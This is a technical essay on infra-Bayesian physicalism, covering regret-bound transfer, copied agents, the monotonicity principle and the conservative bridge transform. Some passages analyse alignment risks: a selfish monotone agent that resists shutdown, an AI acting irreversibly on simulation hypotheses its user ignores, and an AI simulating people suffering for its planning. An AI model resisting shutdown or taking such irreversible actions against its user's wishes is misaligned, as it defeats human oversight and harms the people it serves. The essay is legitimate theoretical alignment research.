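Take an agent that chooses between actions a and b, observes 0 or 1, and then chooses again. Its code could run on five histories, one at the start and four after the first observation, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies. Suppose it plays a, observes 0 and plays b. The physical world then reveals its actions at the start and after (a, 0), but not on the other three histories. The set of manifest facts, α, contains the 2³ = 8 policies consistent with those two actions. Kosoy and Appel prove that the bridge transform of Θ_W gives only this α and its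 smaller versions, so apart from the usual possibility of extra computations, the agent's code runs on exactly the histories that the agent lives through.

Their Corollary 4.3 then says that, for every causal W, every policy π and every Cartesian loss L,

L_pol(π, Θ_W) = W(π; L)

The left side is the physicalist policy loss, using the selfish loss L_phys built from L. The right side is the largest expected value of L over the distributions in W(π). The corollary also requires that, under W, anything the agent reads off a computer is consistent with the agent's policy.

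The equality holds because there is only one copy of the agent and it lives to the end, which makes L_phys equal to L. Extra computations could only lower the loss, so the worst case doesn't include any. Under the fair counterfactual, the agent follows π on every history it lives through. Since W is causal, what the policy would have done on other histories doesn't affect the destiny.

The next step is an independent inference from the corollary. If two losses are equal for every policy, their minimums over all policies are equal too, and so are the regrets:

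L_pol(π, Θ_W) − min over π′ of L_pol(π′, Θ_W) = W(π; L) − min over π′ of W(π′; L)

Any regret bound for a class of causal laws is therefore also a regret bound for the translated class of physicalist hypotheses, with the same policies and rate. So there are nontrivial learnable classes of physicalist hypotheses. The changing horizon causes no problem here, because W specifies the translated hypothesis for each N, and taking L to be the average loss per round gives "regret goes to zero" a clear meaning.

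The transfer needs some care. Kosoy and Appel's sets are finite, so a city could choose only from a finite list of traffic-light timings, and traffic counts would need rounding. Their policies also always give the same action after the same history, whereas Exp3 chooses at random. IUCB avoids this problem because it doesn't use randomness.

For a finite list of episodic hypotheses, a deterministic replacement for Exp3 is easy to construct. The agent sorts the hypotheses by Vᵢ, the loss it can guarantee under each, and starts with the lowest. It follows πᵢ until its total loss over t episodes exceeds Vᵢt + √(t ln N), then drops that hypothesis and moves on to the next. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random variables, it drops the true hypothesis with probability at most 1/N. Every hypothesis that it tries earlier has an equal or lower Vᵢ, so following it can't cost much more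 than following the true one before the agent drops it. If each episode's loss lies between 0 and 1, total regret is at most

√(nN ln N) + n + 1

With four hypotheses and a million episodes, that is about 0.0074 per episode. The equality above gives the same figure for a physicalist agent with the four translated hypotheses.

### What the translation leaves out

The transferred bounds cover very little of what physicalism is meant to handle. In a translated hypothesis, the agent's code runs once through a complete life, and the physical world consists only of that life, which excludes universes with no agent or several copies of it. These hypotheses also save no description length, because W already predicts the agent's observations and so contains whatever bridge rule the agent needed.

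A simplicity prior may give these hypotheses a low weight. Kosoy and Appel point out that the translation has to refer to the agent's source code, so an intelligent physicalist agent gives Cartesian hypotheses a low prior weight. This doesn't affect an agent running IUCB on a fixed class, but an agent that minimizes its average loss under the prior could have high regret on hypotheses with very little prior weight.

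The translation also fails for predictors that simulate the agent in situations that never occur. Kosoy and Appel call laws of this kind pseudocausal. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for a small payment. On tails, it simulates the agent seeing heads, and rewards it if the simulation pays. Let the losses be as follows:

| Policy on heads | Loss on heads | Loss on tails | Cartesian average | Physicalist average |
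|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

A Cartesian agent should pay. But for a physicalist agent, the simulation on tails is a real run of its code, with a real experience of seeing heads. The selfish loss counts only the best-off copy, so on tails it ignores the original and takes the simulated copy's loss, which is 0.2 if the agent pays and 0.1 if it refuses. Refusing therefore looks better. Since the two losses now disagree about which policy is best, we can't infer anything about physicalist regret from a Cartesian regret bound. Kosoy and Appel think agents with unselfish losses should be able to avoid this problem, but they left that for later work.

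A general-purpose computer causes a similar difficulty, because the agent could run its own code on it. Kosoy and Appel handle computers by adding a second group of programs that don't involve the agent. A Turing law describes the outputs of these programs together with the agent's destiny. Corollary 4.5 proves the same equality of losses for Turing laws, provided that the agent's policy isn't entangled with the outputs of the other programs. Every policy must remain possible whatever those programs output.

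Under this assumption, the bridge transform doesn't determine which of the other programs are running, but this doesn't affect the selfish loss, which depends only on runs of the agent's own code. The assumption does exclude an agent that tests a plan by simulating itself. Such an agent should expect to find itself inside the simulation, a possibility a Cartesian agent would never consider. Regret bounds therefore carry over to a physicalist agent that uses its computer for arithmetic or weather forecasts, but not to one that uses it to predict its own behaviour.

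### Agents that get copied

Kosoy's short sketch of "anthropic reinforcement learning" is the nearest thing to a learning theory for agents with several copies. In it, each robot in a population is an ordinary learning agent, but the environment can copy robots. Kosoy asks what a robot drawn at random from the population will remember.

In her first example, a robot in state A moves to state B, and a robot in state B becomes two robots, one in A and one in B. The population starts with one robot in A. After two steps, half the robots remember ABA and half remember ABB. After three steps, only a third have memories that start with ABA, because the robot in B had two successors and the robot in A had one. A Bayesian hypothesis has to assign a single probability to memories starting with ABA, so it can't match a random robot's memory at both times.

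This example has a partial remedy. If the robots have no choice of action, the number of states is finite, and every state can lead to every other, then a standard theorem about matrices shows that the proportions settle into fixed long-run odds as the population grows. A Bayesian robot could learn these odds.

The remedy fails when the robots have a choice of actions. Suppose one action sends each robot to A or B with equal probability, another duplicates every robot in A, and a third duplicates every robot in B. Two thirds of the robots remember that the last randomization took them to A if they alternate between randomizing and duplicating A, but only a third do if they alternate between randomizing and duplicating B. The odds were even in both cases, so what a typical robot remembers about a random event depends on what the robots did afterwards. Kosoy compares this to Newcomb's problem.

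Her proposed solution is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis with an opponent called Murphy. Murphy picks a time n and guesses the robots' policy up to that time. He simulates the whole population under that policy, draws one robot's history at random, and shows its observations to the agent. If the agent ever deviates from Murphy's guess, it receives the maximum reward from then on, so Murphy has no reason to guess wrong. The agent also receives the maximum reward after time n. This hypothesis fits what the average robot sees at every time, which no single Bayesian hypothesis can do in general.

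The arithmetic in the examples proves that Bayesian hypotheses have problems. The positive part is an incomplete argument. Kosoy assumes the hypothesis is learnable and concludes that the robots' average reward will eventually be close to the best the hypothesis guarantees. She thinks this should equal the best average reward any policy could achieve, but says it would be interesting to verify. She gives no regret bound or rate.

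Even a complete proof wouldn't directly apply to physicalist agents. The robots are still Cartesian. The model specifies in advance how many there are and what each one sees, and it contains no programs for a bridge transform to find. The robots also care about the average robot, while Kosoy and Appel's selfish agent cares only about its best-off copy.

Under the monotonicity principle, a physicalist agent can't average its loss over its copies. Averaging would remove one of the difficulties with physicalist regret. In the earlier example with fifty rooms, an agent that followed the light would have an average loss of 0.1, and one that always did the opposite would have an average loss of 0.9, however many rooms there were.

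## The monotonicity principle and the objections to it

Averaging over copies is one of many preferences that the monotonicity principle forbids. Under the principle, an agent can't prefer that a computation not run, so it can't object to someone's torture unless the torture causes something better to be lost. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy calls this "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework". But the principle is hard to discard, because the reconstructed regret argument for physicalist agents relied on the assumption that extra computations never raise the loss.

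### Why a physicalist agent can't object to a computation

The principle follows from downward closure, which prevents the bridge transform from ever ruling out that a program is running. If the agent dislikes a program, the worst case includes that program whatever the agent does, so the dislike doesn't affect its choices.

On AXRP, Kosoy attributes this to the lack of a finest level of description. She says that, for all the agent knows, something smaller than quantum fields could encode lots of suffering humans.

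The formal version is Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1. Given any loss L, define a new loss by

L_max(y, α) = max over α′ ⊆ α with y ∈ α′ of L(y, α′)

A smaller α means more running computations, so L_max assigns each situation the highest loss that could result from adding computations to it. This is the smallest monotone loss that is never below L. The proposition states that every downward-closed belief Λ gives the two losses the same worst-case expected value:

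Λ(L) = Λ(L_max)

L and L_max have the same worst case. L_max is never below L, so its worst case can't be lower. For the other direction, take the contribution in Λ with the highest expected L_max, and replace each α in it with the smaller set α′ where L reaches its maximum. Λ is downward closed, so it also contains this altered contribution. The altered contribution's expected L equals the original's expected L_max, so the worst case for L is at least as high as the worst case for L_max.

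Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the loss to be monotone from the start. Their argument has a small gap, because the proposition is about beliefs, while an agent compares policies. The fair counterfactual first discards every contribution in which the agent breaks its policy on a genuine history. Shrinking α can make more histories genuine, so the agent may have to discard the altered contribution in the proof. The argument still works for extra computations that don't affect which of the agent's histories are genuine, such as a stranger's life in a distant galaxy. Those computations are enough to raise the main moral objection. For some selfish losses, though, an agent could choose different policies under L and L_max.

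### Red rooms and green rooms

When a reader asked what the principle meant in plain terms, Kosoy replied with an example of a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The agent has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. Let R be the program that computes its decision after seeing a red room, and let G be the same for a green room. If we ignore partial information about the programs and what they output, the universe can run neither program, R alone, G alone, or both. The principle imposes four inequalities:

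- L(neither) ≥ L(R)
- L(neither) ≥ L(G)
- L(R) ≥ L(both)
- L(G) ≥ L(both)

So "neither" must be the worst case and "both" must be the best. The agent may still prefer one room to the other, because no inequality compares L(R) with L(G). With losses of 1 for neither, 0.8 for R, 0.2 for G and 0.1 for both, it would choose a green room over a red one if it couldn't have both.

What it can't do is prefer not existing to being in a red room. Suppose a designer tries to build an agent that hates red rooms, using the losses in the middle column:

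| Programs running | Intended loss | Nearest monotone loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| R only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| G only | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The intended loss breaks two of the inequalities, since 0.5 is less than 0.9 and 0.1 is less than 0.4. In the last column, running R doesn't change the loss, whether or not G is running.

Suppose this agent is in a green room with a button that creates a copy of it in a red room and lowers its loss by 0.01 in some other way. By the designer's figures, pressing the button raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.39. But if the agent doesn't press it, the worst case is that R is already running somewhere, which gives a loss of 0.4. That is higher than 0.39, so the agent presses the button.

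### Worlds worse than nothing

For a selfish agent, death has to be the worst outcome, and an extra copy can never make things worse, even if the copy is miserable. Kosoy and Appel point out that this makes it harder to get a selfish agent to shut down. For an agent that cares about other things, the worst outcome is the destruction of everything it cares about. Creating another world with no causal connection to this one can't be bad on balance, whatever happens there. (The loss can also depend on what the programs output, but Kosoy doesn't think that this changes the picture much.)

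Most people would disagree with the monotonicity principle. They can imagine a life so painful that death would be better, or a world with so much suffering that it would be better if it didn't exist. Filan gave a mild version of this objection on AXRP, in which one program is a happy person and another is an unfortunate person who wishes not to exist. Someone could reasonably want the universe to run the first program but not the second. A physicalist agent can prefer the happy life if it has to choose between them, but it can't prefer an empty universe to one that contains only the unfortunate person.

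About a year after publishing the theory, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. She wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". When someone asked how the theory could model humans at all, her short answer was that she didn't know.

### Four possible responses

Kosoy and Appel listed four responses in the original work, roughly from most to least plausible. They didn't commit to any of them.

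On this view, a perfect physicalist must obey the principle, but there is no reason to expect humans to be perfect physicalists. Our ancestors didn't need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as metaphysically special. Kosoy later added that people are still confused about free will, quantum physics and how to reason about their own existence, none of which should confuse a physicalist agent. Describing human preferences might therefore require a theory of Cartesian agents who live in a physicalist universe. Such a theory could include an extra rule that predicts which of several copies a person will experience being.

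This is a reasonable explanation of why humans break the principle, but it isn't much evidence that they are wrong to break it. Many people who think that minds are computations still believe that some lives are worse than nothing. The explanation also does little to help anyone who wants to use the theory to build an AI that serves humans, because the AI would still be unable to share some of their preferences. Kosoy acknowledges this problem for physicalist superimitation, her proposal for aligning an AI using this theory. She has also suggested a stranger version, in which humans who thought for long enough would correctly come to believe that a physicalist simulator or deity runs their world.

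**The formalism is wrong.** Kosoy and Appel mentioned an easy way to avoid monotonicity: keep only the maximal points of the bridge transform, where as few computations are running as the hypothesis allows, and mixtures of those points. The agent could then be confident that a program isn't running, but a more detailed description of the world could contradict that conclusion, as the memory cell behind the light would have done. Kosoy and Appel expected that losing these refinement properties would damage the agent's ability to learn in some way, but gave no argument.

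Kosoy has since developed this workaround into the conservative bridge transform. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows by a counterexample that the new transform does lose one of the refinement properties, and calls the original discussion of monotonicity obsolete. Calling it obsolete may be premature, since nobody has proved a learning guarantee for either version of the bridge transform.

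**An agent can never be sure that death is final.** It has no experience of what follows its own death, so unless its prior is dogmatic, it gives some probability to an afterlife. This makes dying better than the absolute worst case. Someone who would rather die than suffer may therefore have a monotone loss and a prior that allows for an afterlife.

Suppose true death has a loss of 1, a life of terrible pain has a loss of 0.95, and a pleasant afterlife has a loss of 0.2. If the agent gives the afterlife a probability of q, its expected loss from dying is

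(1 − q) · 1 + q · 0.2 = 1 − 0.8q

This is below 0.95 if q is greater than 0.0625. For a less terrible life with a loss of 0.8, q would have to be greater than 0.25. These probabilities are quite high for someone who says that death is the end. The hypothesis would also have to guarantee at least some chance of an afterlife, because if it only left the possibility open, the agent would assume the worst.

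Kosoy and Appel say that similar reasoning applies to unselfish agents. But it is hard to apply to the red-room button, or to a decision about whether to create a separate world full of suffering. Nobody dies if the agent doesn't create that world, so doubts about death don't explain a preference against creating it.

We could instead accept the principle and conclude that our intuitions about hell are wrong. Kosoy has suggested two ways to make this easier to accept. One starts from the natural physicalist view that only the best-off future copy of a person matters. If there is always a "dead copy" of the person, then the experiences of someone whose apparent future is worse than death might continue in the dead copy, and the people in hell might have no experiences at all. This would remove the conflict, but only by denying that the suffering in the example is real.

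Her other suggestion is that the universe is effectively finite and can run only so many computations, so running some leaves less room for the ones the agent values. Suppose there is room for 100 lives, and each happy life lowers the loss by 0.01, starting from 1. With 90 happy lives and 10 miserable ones, the loss is 0.1. Replacing the miserable lives with happy ones lowers it to zero, so the agent has a reason to do that. Replacing them with empty space leaves the loss at 0.1. The agent therefore avoids suffering when happiness can take its place but is otherwise indifferent to it, which is still very different from what most people believe.

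Whichever response is right, Kosoy and Appel thought it made sense to keep studying monotone agents. Doing so might lead them to a natural extension of the theory that allows other preferences. If no such extension exists, the work would at least help establish what a better theory has to do.

### Giving the user a special place

Kosoy has also proposed a variant for the case where humans really are Cartesian agents. The AI still regards itself as an ordinary part of the universe, but it treats its user as privileged. She calls such an AI transcartesian.

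Each hypothesis now includes a function τ, which takes a physical state x and returns the user's history of actions and observations. The hypothesis must also respect the user's source code, G₀. If τ(x) contains the action a after a history h, then G₀ must return a for h in the computational universe y. The AI's loss can be any function of the user's history:

L: (A₀ × O₀)^≤ω → ℝ

where A₀ and O₀ are the user's possible actions and observations, and the exponent means that the history may have any length, including infinite length.

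This loss doesn't have to be monotone because it doesn't depend on α. Downward closure lets the worst case include extra computations, but it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the physical state, and τ reads the user's life directly from that state. A designer could therefore assign a loss of 1 to the user's torture, 0.6 to their death and 0 to a pleasant life. The AI would then prefer the user's death to their torture.

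The drawback is that τ is a bridge rule. The AI no longer needs a bridge rule for itself, but the user's bridge rule lowers the prior weight of the AI's hypotheses, so a transcartesian agent loses much of the expected advantage in learning speed.

It also becomes more vulnerable to simulation hypotheses that a physicalist agent would consider unlikely. Kosoy argues that this isn't an alignment problem, because the user would find any such hypothesis just as compelling, so the agent and user would still agree about the world. This is true of an ideal user with the same prior. But a real user may never think of the hypothesis, or may refuse to act on it, while a much more capable AI takes it seriously and does something irreversible.

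The exemption also covers only what happens to the user. If the user cares about strangers they will never observe, the designer can add a loss term that depends on which computations are running, but Kosoy requires that term to be monotone. The AI could then prefer the user's death to the user's torture, but not a stranger's death to the stranger's torture. She says the framework can be extended to users with hidden rewards, which might help, but she doesn't work out the details.

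### Does the principle need physicalism?

Dávid Matolcsi, who has written several explanations and critiques of infra-Bayesianism, thinks the monotonicity principle follows from infra-Bayesianism itself, given some extra assumptions he considers reasonable. He therefore argues that the problem is not limited to physicalism.

His main assumption is that the badness of torturing n identical copies of a person in exactly the same way grows more slowly than n. He supports this with the example of the computer that performs every step twice to check for errors, which Kosoy also uses to argue against counting copies. It seems wrong that this check should make a simulated torture twice as bad. His argument holds whether the badness stops growing after the first copy or grows with the logarithm or the square root of n.

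He also assumes that an infra-Bayesian agent expects the worst of everything it has no information about. If it knows nothing about the inside of quarks, it acts as if they contained enormous numbers of tiny copies of every possible torture. It doesn't imagine hidden copies of anything good, because that would make the situation better.

Matolcsi then offers the agent a deal. If it creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years, a child gets an ice cream. The agent acts as if countless copies of this person were already suffering in exactly this way, so one more adds almost nothing. The child's ice cream, on the other hand, is the only one of its kind. To put numbers on this, suppose that the first torture is a million times as bad as the ice cream is good, and that the agent assumes a trillion hidden copies of the torture:

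| How badness grows with the number of copies | Badness of one more torture, in ice creams | Does the agent accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all after the first | 0 | Yes |
| Logarithm | About 0.000001 | Yes |
| Square root | 0.5 | Yes |
| In proportion | 1,000,000 | No |

An ordinary Bayesian might also believe that the universe is big enough to contain many copies of everything. But it would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so both would lose importance together and it would still refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent accepts because its pessimism is one-sided. Matolcsi notes that counting every copy in full would fix the example, but Kosoy and Appel's theory would then need reworking, because it doesn't count copies at all. Even with that fix, he thinks the example points to a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism.

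Kosoy replied that infra-Bayesianism implies monotonicity only if the agent's uncertainty always allows for anything to be simulated somewhere. The physicalist theory includes this assumption because it makes hypotheses behave well when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectures that this good behaviour is important for learning, but says nobody knows whether it is necessary.

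Her reply seems right about ordinary infra-Bayesian agents. They assume the worst within each hypothesis, but they also have a prior over hypotheses, some of which can rule out hidden tortures. In the square-root case from the table, suppose the prior gives weight w to a hypothesis under which there are no hidden copies. By taking the deal, the agent loses about a million ice creams under that hypothesis and gains half an ice cream under the others, so it refuses if w is greater than about one in two million. Observations might never confirm that quarks are empty, but the agent can refuse without confirmation if its prior gives the idea even a little weight.

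Matolcsi's argument also works only if the loss depends on things the agent never observes. The usual Cartesian loss can rank experiences in any way the designer likes, but hidden tortures don't affect it. Physicalism therefore contributes to the problem, because it makes the loss depend on computations anywhere in the universe, and the bridge transform removes every hypothesis that would let the agent be confident that one of them isn't running.

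### How badly would a monotone AI serve its user?

Kosoy and Appel considered what would happen if someone built an AI on the original theory anyway. In their toy model, the user has preferences about a cellular automaton, such as the Game of Life. The AI somehow learns these preferences and converts them into a physicalist loss in the same way as for the glider-loving agent. They argue that in all probable scenarios the result would be pretty close to the best possible for the user, with two kinds of exception.

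In one scenario, the AI must choose between the destruction of everything and an even worse future, and it chooses the worse future. Kosoy and Appel say that if these are the only options, something has probably gone terribly wrong already.

However, the same mistake can affect ordinary decisions about risk. Suppose the user gives a good future a loss of 0, extinction a loss of 0.5 and a hellish future a loss of 1. The AI has to treat extinction as at least as bad as the hellish future, so it gives both a loss of 1.

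| Plan | Chance of extinction | Chance of hell | User's expected loss | AI's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 11% | 0 | 0.055 | 0.11 |

The user prefers plan B, but the AI chooses plan A. Both plans will most likely lead to a good future, and nothing has gone wrong yet when the AI makes its choice.

The other exception is an AI that creates several disconnected worlds, some good for the user and some bad. The AI doesn't count the bad ones against the good ones. Kosoy and Appel think it would usually have no incentive to create such worlds, but they mention that an AI looking for a compromise between several users might make a separate world for each. Suppose Alice and Bob would each have a loss of 0.3 in a shared world. With separate worlds, each has a loss of 0.05 from their own world, but Alice's world contains things that Bob considers atrocities,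 and he would give it a loss of 0.9. If Bob cares equally about both worlds, his real loss is 0.475, but the AI counts only the 0.05 and so judges the separate worlds to be much better than the shared one.

Planning could also give an AI an incentive to simulate people suffering. To predict how people would react to a disaster, it might run detailed simulations of them living through one. A monotone AI gets useful predictions from the simulations and doesn't count the simulated people's suffering as bad, so it has a reason to run them even if it has only one user.

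Kosoy and Appel expect the problems to be milder for methods that don't require an AI to learn its user's loss function. One example is iterated distillation and amplification, where developers train an AI to imitate a person and then use many copies of it to help train a more capable one. Kosoy and Appel conclude that the principle might not cause egregious misalignment in practice, but say the question needs more careful analysis because they could easily have missed a way for things to go wrong. Matolcsi strongly rejects the idea that an AI would cause little suffering merely because happiness is a better use of the same resources.

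## Removing monotonicity, and what that does to learning

An agent can object to a computation only if its beliefs can rule that computation out. Kosoy devised a version of the theory in which beliefs can do this, and Ogren wrote it up with proofs in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (April 2025). This version has no monotonicity principle, but it lacks a property that Kosoy and Appel expected learning to depend on.

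### Beliefs directly about what is running

The original theory starts from a belief about programs and physics, and uses the bridge transform to get a belief about pairs (y, α), where y is a computational universe and α is its manifest facts. The new version starts with a belief about these pairs. When a reader of the 2021 work asked what the physical states were for, Kosoy replied that the theory might not need them. The agent could have a simplicity prior over beliefs about (y, α), limited to beliefs that the bridge transform leaves unchanged. Those beliefs are all downward closed, so this would have kept the monotonicity principle. The 2025 definition places a weaker condition on beliefs.

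Ogren's Definition 3 calls the new kind of belief a computationalist hypothesis. It is a closed, convex set Λ of contributions over pairs (y, α), which also contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, and it meets two conditions:

1. supp Λ ⊆ elΓ
2. for every function s: Γ → Γ, χ (s × id)∗ Λ ⊆ Λ

Condition 1 still requires y to be in α. Condition 2 requires that applying the bridge transform's exchange to any contribution in Λ gives a result that is also in Λ.

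Suppose 7 × 9 is the only program and the agent considers two answers, 63 and 16. The pair (63, {16, 63}) means that the answer is 63 but nothing in the universe computes it. Suppose Λ allows certainty in this pair, and let s send both answers to 16. The exchange then gives certainty in (16, {16, 63}), so Λ must allow that too, and the agent can't be sure of the answer. Certainty in (63, {63}) doesn't have this consequence, because 16 isn't in {63} and the exchange deletes everything. An agent can therefore be sure that 7 × 9 is 63 only if it is also sure that something computes it.

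The same rule applies to partial confidence. If some contribution in Λ assigns probability 0.1 to the possibility that nothing computes 7 × 9, the exchange produces a contribution that assigns probability 0.1 to the answer 16. So the upper probability of a wrong answer is at least as high as the upper probability that nothing computes the right one.

Condition 2 also restricts beliefs about how programs depend on each other. Suppose program P can output only 0 or 1, and a laboratory computer starts program Q if P outputs 0. Nothing else runs Q. If P's output could decide whether Q runs without P running, some α would contain both a universe where P outputs 0 and one where it outputs 1. Condition 2 would let us exchange these universes without changing α. But α determines whether Q is running, so Q would have to be running for both outputs or for neither, which contradicts the setup. P must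 therefore be running. If P had a third possible output, α would only have to separate 0 from the other two, and P might be only partly running. Ogren's Proposition 4 generalizes this argument.

An agent can combine two computationalist hypotheses by accepting both (their intersection), leaving open which of them holds (their convex hull), or weighting them by probability, and the result is still a valid hypothesis. According to Kosoy, the first two operations didn't preserve the original theory's condition. Ogren regards the fact that all three operations produce valid computationalist hypotheses as weak evidence that the definition is natural. A valid result isn't necessarily useful, since the intersection of two contradictory hypotheses contains only the contribution that is zero everywhere.

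### The conservative bridge transform

Theories of physics still describe physical states, so the agent needs a way to get from a physicalist hypothesis Θ to a computationalist one. The original bridge transform, which Ogren calls liberal, can't do this job alone because it never rules a program out. The conservative bridge transform, CBr(Θ), starts from the original and removes the unnecessary computations in four steps:

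1. Keep only the maximal contributions in Br(Θ). A contribution is maximal if enlarging any α in it, or adding probability anywhere, would take it outside Br(Θ).
2. Apply the exchange from condition 2 to these contributions, for every s, and include the results.
3. Take the closed convex hull, which adds all mixtures and limits.
4. Add every contribution that is no larger than one already in the set.

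A larger α means fewer running computations, so step 1 keeps the contributions in which as few computations run as the hypothesis allows. Step 4 may lower probabilities, but it never shrinks an α. In Kosoy's informal reading, a program doesn't run unless the physical hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

For the dead screen, which stays dark whatever the program outputs, the original transform allows both that the program is running and that it isn't. A contribution in which it runs isn't maximal, because we can enlarge α from {0} to {0, 1} and stay inside Br(Θ). Step 1 therefore removes it, and the later steps don't bring it back. For the screen that always shows the output, every α is already as large as it can be.

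| Screen | Original transform | Conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Dark whatever the output | Running or not running | Not running |
| Shows the output | Running | Running |

This fixes the example of the agent that hates red rooms. The agent is in a green room with a button that creates a copy of it in a red room. If its hypothesis doesn't already require a copy in a red room, leaving the button alone has a loss of 0.1, as the designer intended, and pressing it has a loss of 0.39. The agent therefore leaves it alone, whereas under the original transform it pressed the button.

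Ogren proves that CBr(Θ) always yields a valid computationalist hypothesis once the agent forgets the physical state. Ogren also proves that the transform is idempotent, meaning a second application changes nothing. The second application treats the manifest facts as the physical state, so each contribution contains two sets, the old α and the α that the transform computes from it. The computed set is never larger than the old one, and the two are equal in every maximal contribution, so the transform returns the hypothesis it started with. Ogren concludes that every computationalist hypothesis is the conservative bridge transform of some physical belief, including hypotheses under which certain programs aren't running.

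These results concern the transform, not agents that use it. Ogren also mentions that several proofs in the earlier work on quantum mechanics rely on the monotonicity principle, so the new version has yet to be applied to quantum mechanics.

### When a narrower belief raises the loss

Under the original transform, an agent that narrows its belief never adds a new possibility about what is running. Ogren gives a counterexample to this for the conservative transform. The example has one program with two possible outputs, so Γ = {1, 2}, and one possible physical state.

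As in the dead screen example, the agent at first knows nothing about the output, and the conservative transform gives the result that the program isn't running. Now suppose the agent becomes certain that the output is 1. A contribution with α = {1, 2} would fail the original transform's test, because exchanging 1 for 2 would give an output the agent has ruled out. Only α = {1} is left, so the program is certainly running.

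Give the agent a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't:

| What the agent believes | Worst-case loss, conservative | Worst-case loss, original |
|---|---|---|
| The output is 1 or 2 | 0 | 1 |
| The output is 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent has raised its worst-case loss from 0 to 1 by ruling out a possibility. Under the original transform, the loss stays at 1 because the program might have been running all along.

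Nothing physical has changed between the two rows. The program counts as running in the second because both transforms treat as manifest any fact that a hypothesis asserts. Kosoy and Appel defended this treatment by pointing out that an agent's knowledge is itself a physical trace of the fact, but the world here has only one possible state, so it can't contain a trace. The first row is also odd, because the agent started with no information about how the program and the physical world are related, and the conservative transform turned this into certainty that they are unrelated.

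A short independent argument shows that a cleverer definition wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose a transform produces valid computationalist hypotheses, preserves the agent's beliefs about outputs, and gives "not running" in the first row. When the agent becomes certain that the output is 1, the new hypothesis must also make that output certain. Condition 2 then requires the program to be running, which the earlier hypothesis ruled out. So a transform that meets the first two requirements can't both rule programs out and respect every narrowing of belief. Ogren would like to find a list of properties that only one bridge transform satisfies, but any such list will have to leave out at least one of these properties.

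Adding physical detail causes the same problem. If a memory cell behind the dead screen holds the program's output, adding that cell to the description changes the conservative transform's result from "not running" to "running".

### Does this spoil learning?

Kosoy and Appel expected in 2021 that keeping only the maximal points would "spoil ability to learn in some way", but they didn't say how. According to a later note in the same work, there do seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle, but the warning is still there. Nobody appears to have proved or disproved that the conservative transform damages learning.

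The definitions settle part of the question. The two arguments below are independent inferences from them, not published results, and assume finite sets and losses between 0 and 1.

If an agent's loss is monotone, changing the transform makes no difference. Every contribution in CBr(Θ) is also in Br(Θ), so the worst-case loss under the conservative transform can't be higher than under the original. It can't be lower either. The worst contribution that the original transform allows for a policy has a maximal contribution above it, so we can enlarge its sets α until it fits inside CBr(Θ). Because the loss is monotone, this enlargement never lowers the expected loss. The enlarged contribution still fits the policy, because a larger α leaves fewer genuine histories on which the agent must follow the policy. Every policy therefore has the same loss and regret under both transforms. In particular,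 the bounds for translated Cartesian hypotheses still hold.

The reconstructed proof about low-loss experiments still works when the loss isn't monotone. It used monotonicity to ignore extra runs of the agent's code after a wrong result, but the conservative transform can rule out those runs directly. If the hypothesis limits their probability to δ, regret is at most c + δ for any loss between 0 and 1, where c is the loss the experiment adds.

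Without monotonicity, however, experiments may add a lot to the agent's loss. Suppose the agent wants to know what a program outputs, but its loss rises by 0.7 if the program runs, which can't happen to a monotone agent. If running the program is the only reliable way to find out, c can be as high as 0.7.

More seriously, removing monotonicity weakens what a regret bound guarantees. For example, say a locked box contains a computer with a dark screen. The agent's loss is 0.7 if program P runs, and switching the computer off adds 0.3. One hypothesis describes only the screen. A more detailed hypothesis also describes a memory cell that holds P's output while the computer is on.

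| | Leave it on | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Original transform, either hypothesis | 0.7 | 1 |
| Conservative transform, screen only | 0 | 0.3 |
| Conservative transform, screen and memory cell | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The original transform always allows P to be running somewhere, so the agent sees no benefit in switching the computer off. With the conservative transform and the full description, the agent sensibly switches the computer off, but given only the description of the screen, it leaves the computer on. Its regret under that hypothesis is zero, and its worst-case loss is supposedly zero too, but its actual loss is 0.7 if the memory cell exists.

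Infra-Bayesianism was meant to prevent this kind of surprise by making the worst case cover whatever a description leaves out. The original transform does this, but it also imposes monotonicity. With the conservative transform, a true but incomplete description can give a worst case that is far too low.

A designer can repair the example by using a hypothesis that leaves open whether the memory cell exists. The worst case for leaving the computer on is then 0.7, and the agent switches it off. This improves on the original theory because the agent can allow for one hidden computation without allowing for all of them. But someone has to think of the memory cell first. If the designer instead allows for every hidden computation everywhere, to be safe, then P might be running no matter what the agent does, and the monotonicity principle applies again.

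### Learning that a program is not running

Kosoy thinks the monotonicity principle reflected a fact about learning that remains true without the principle. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that a program isn't running.

Suppose a box prints a six-digit string, and the agent later runs P on its own computer and gets the same string. If P's output was equally likely to be any six-digit string, the chance of a coincidence is one in a million, so the agent has good evidence that the box's contents depend on P. No comparable observation would show that P isn't running. The agent can look for a memory cell, check the wiring and examine the chips, but the output might still be stored somewhere it hasn't searched, such as in the positions of a few atoms.

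The conservative transform doesn't change this. It lets an agent be certain that P isn't running, but that certainty comes from the hypothesis and the rule that programs don't run without a reason, not from observation.

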